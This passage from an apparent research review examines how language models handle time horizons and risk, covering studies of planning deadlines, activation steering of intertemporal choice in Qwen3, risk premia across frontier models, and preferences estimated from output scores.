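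The data can't show whether the Claude models consider when the money arrives or, as the researchers argue, simply choose the short-term option for any horizon under ten years. The larger payment always arrived after exactly ten years, so both rules would lead to the same choices. The researchers also cite the smaller Claude models, which often chose according to the order of the options at horizons of 20 and 50 years. But both payments arrive in time at those horizons, so this doesn't show how the models handle a payment that would come too late. Moving the larger payment to year three and setting a horizon of five years would distinguish the two rules.

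This experiment measures whether a model applies a deadline given in the prompt. A model could do that perfectly without learning any deadline or planning horizon from the people who wrote its training text.

### Near and far inside the model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for time horizons in the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They gave it 4,588 prompts, most of which stated a horizon, ranging from seconds to centuries. The activations formed clusters ordered by horizon length. The direction that separated short horizons from long ones varied across positions in the prompt, then settled at the end of the user's turn. Over the next few tokens, attention turned this ordered information into a choice between the short-term and long-term options.

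The model represents a stated horizon in some detail, but it chose by position when the horizon was one to five years. Finding a horizon in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network will use it correctly.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk found a related direction in a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They averaged the activations for long-term answers, such as where a project should be in ten years, and subtracted the average for short-term answers. The resulting direction distinguished the two kinds of answer in 96 percent of new examples and in 77 percent of examples that contained no explicit time words.

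They then steered the model along this direction while it chose between money now and money later. Without steering, the model was indifferent when the later payment was 2.67 times the immediate one, on average across delays. Strong steering toward the short term raised this ratio to 8.34, and equally strong steering toward the long term lowered it to 1.12. Random directions of the same size had smaller effects that didn't consistently match the direction of steering.

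This shows that the model represents some difference between short-term and long-term thinking and that changing this representation affects choices about money, but not that the model contains a discount factor or a planning horizon. As Mráz and Shenk acknowledge, the long-term answers were also more abstract and less urgent, so the direction may capture those differences too. The strongest steering was large, more than a third of the usual size of the activations in their first experiment.

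With the strongest short-term steering, the model always took the immediate sum, even over 100 times as much in ten years. This fits both a planning horizon of less than ten years and ordinary discounting with a γ below 0.63 per year. Offering still larger delayed sums would help distinguish the two.

### Caution that grows with the stakes

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* measured risk preferences in models that had no special training on gambles, unlike the models fine-tuned to copy an agent with capped utility. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. The researchers varied a sure alternative to find each model's certainty equivalent. The risk premium is the percentage by which the certainty equivalent falls below the gamble's expected value.

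| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |

The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, while the two open models stayed close to risk-neutral. The frontier models' increase in caution was much weaker than the effect of the utility cap in the fine-tuning experiments. An agent with that cap (α = 0.01 per dollar) would have a risk premium of 1 percent at $10, 43 percent at $1,000 and almost 50 percent at $10 million. An agent with logarithmic utility, which has no cap, would have a premium of 13 percent at every level.

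The researchers are unsure why the frontier models behave this way and suggest two possibilities. The models may reproduce a pattern in human text, since experiments with real money have found that people grow more cautious as stakes rise. Or later training may have taught them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

The first explanation would need to account for why Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, which also learned from human text, don't show the pattern. The second fits with what *AI as Decision-Maker* found, that fine-tuning a model toward ethical values makes it more cautious, though this result is about overall caution, not about how caution grows with the stakes. A direct test would be to give a frontier model the same gambles before and after its later training.

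Models may also seem risk-neutral because they calculate expected values. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered several generations of OpenAI models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 valued this at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on the scale used. Older models were closer to neutral when the prompt asked for reasoning or showed all the guaranteed amounts together, which makes the calculation easier. If newer models usually do this arithmetic, their answers may reveal little about risk attitudes learned from human text.

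In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated preferences from the internal scores that determine how likely a model is to produce each option, rather than from written answers. A language model turns these scores into probabilities with the same formula that economists use for people with random tastes, so the scores can serve as estimates of value. All 12 models were risk-averse in an investment task, but the estimated preferences changed with the prompt.
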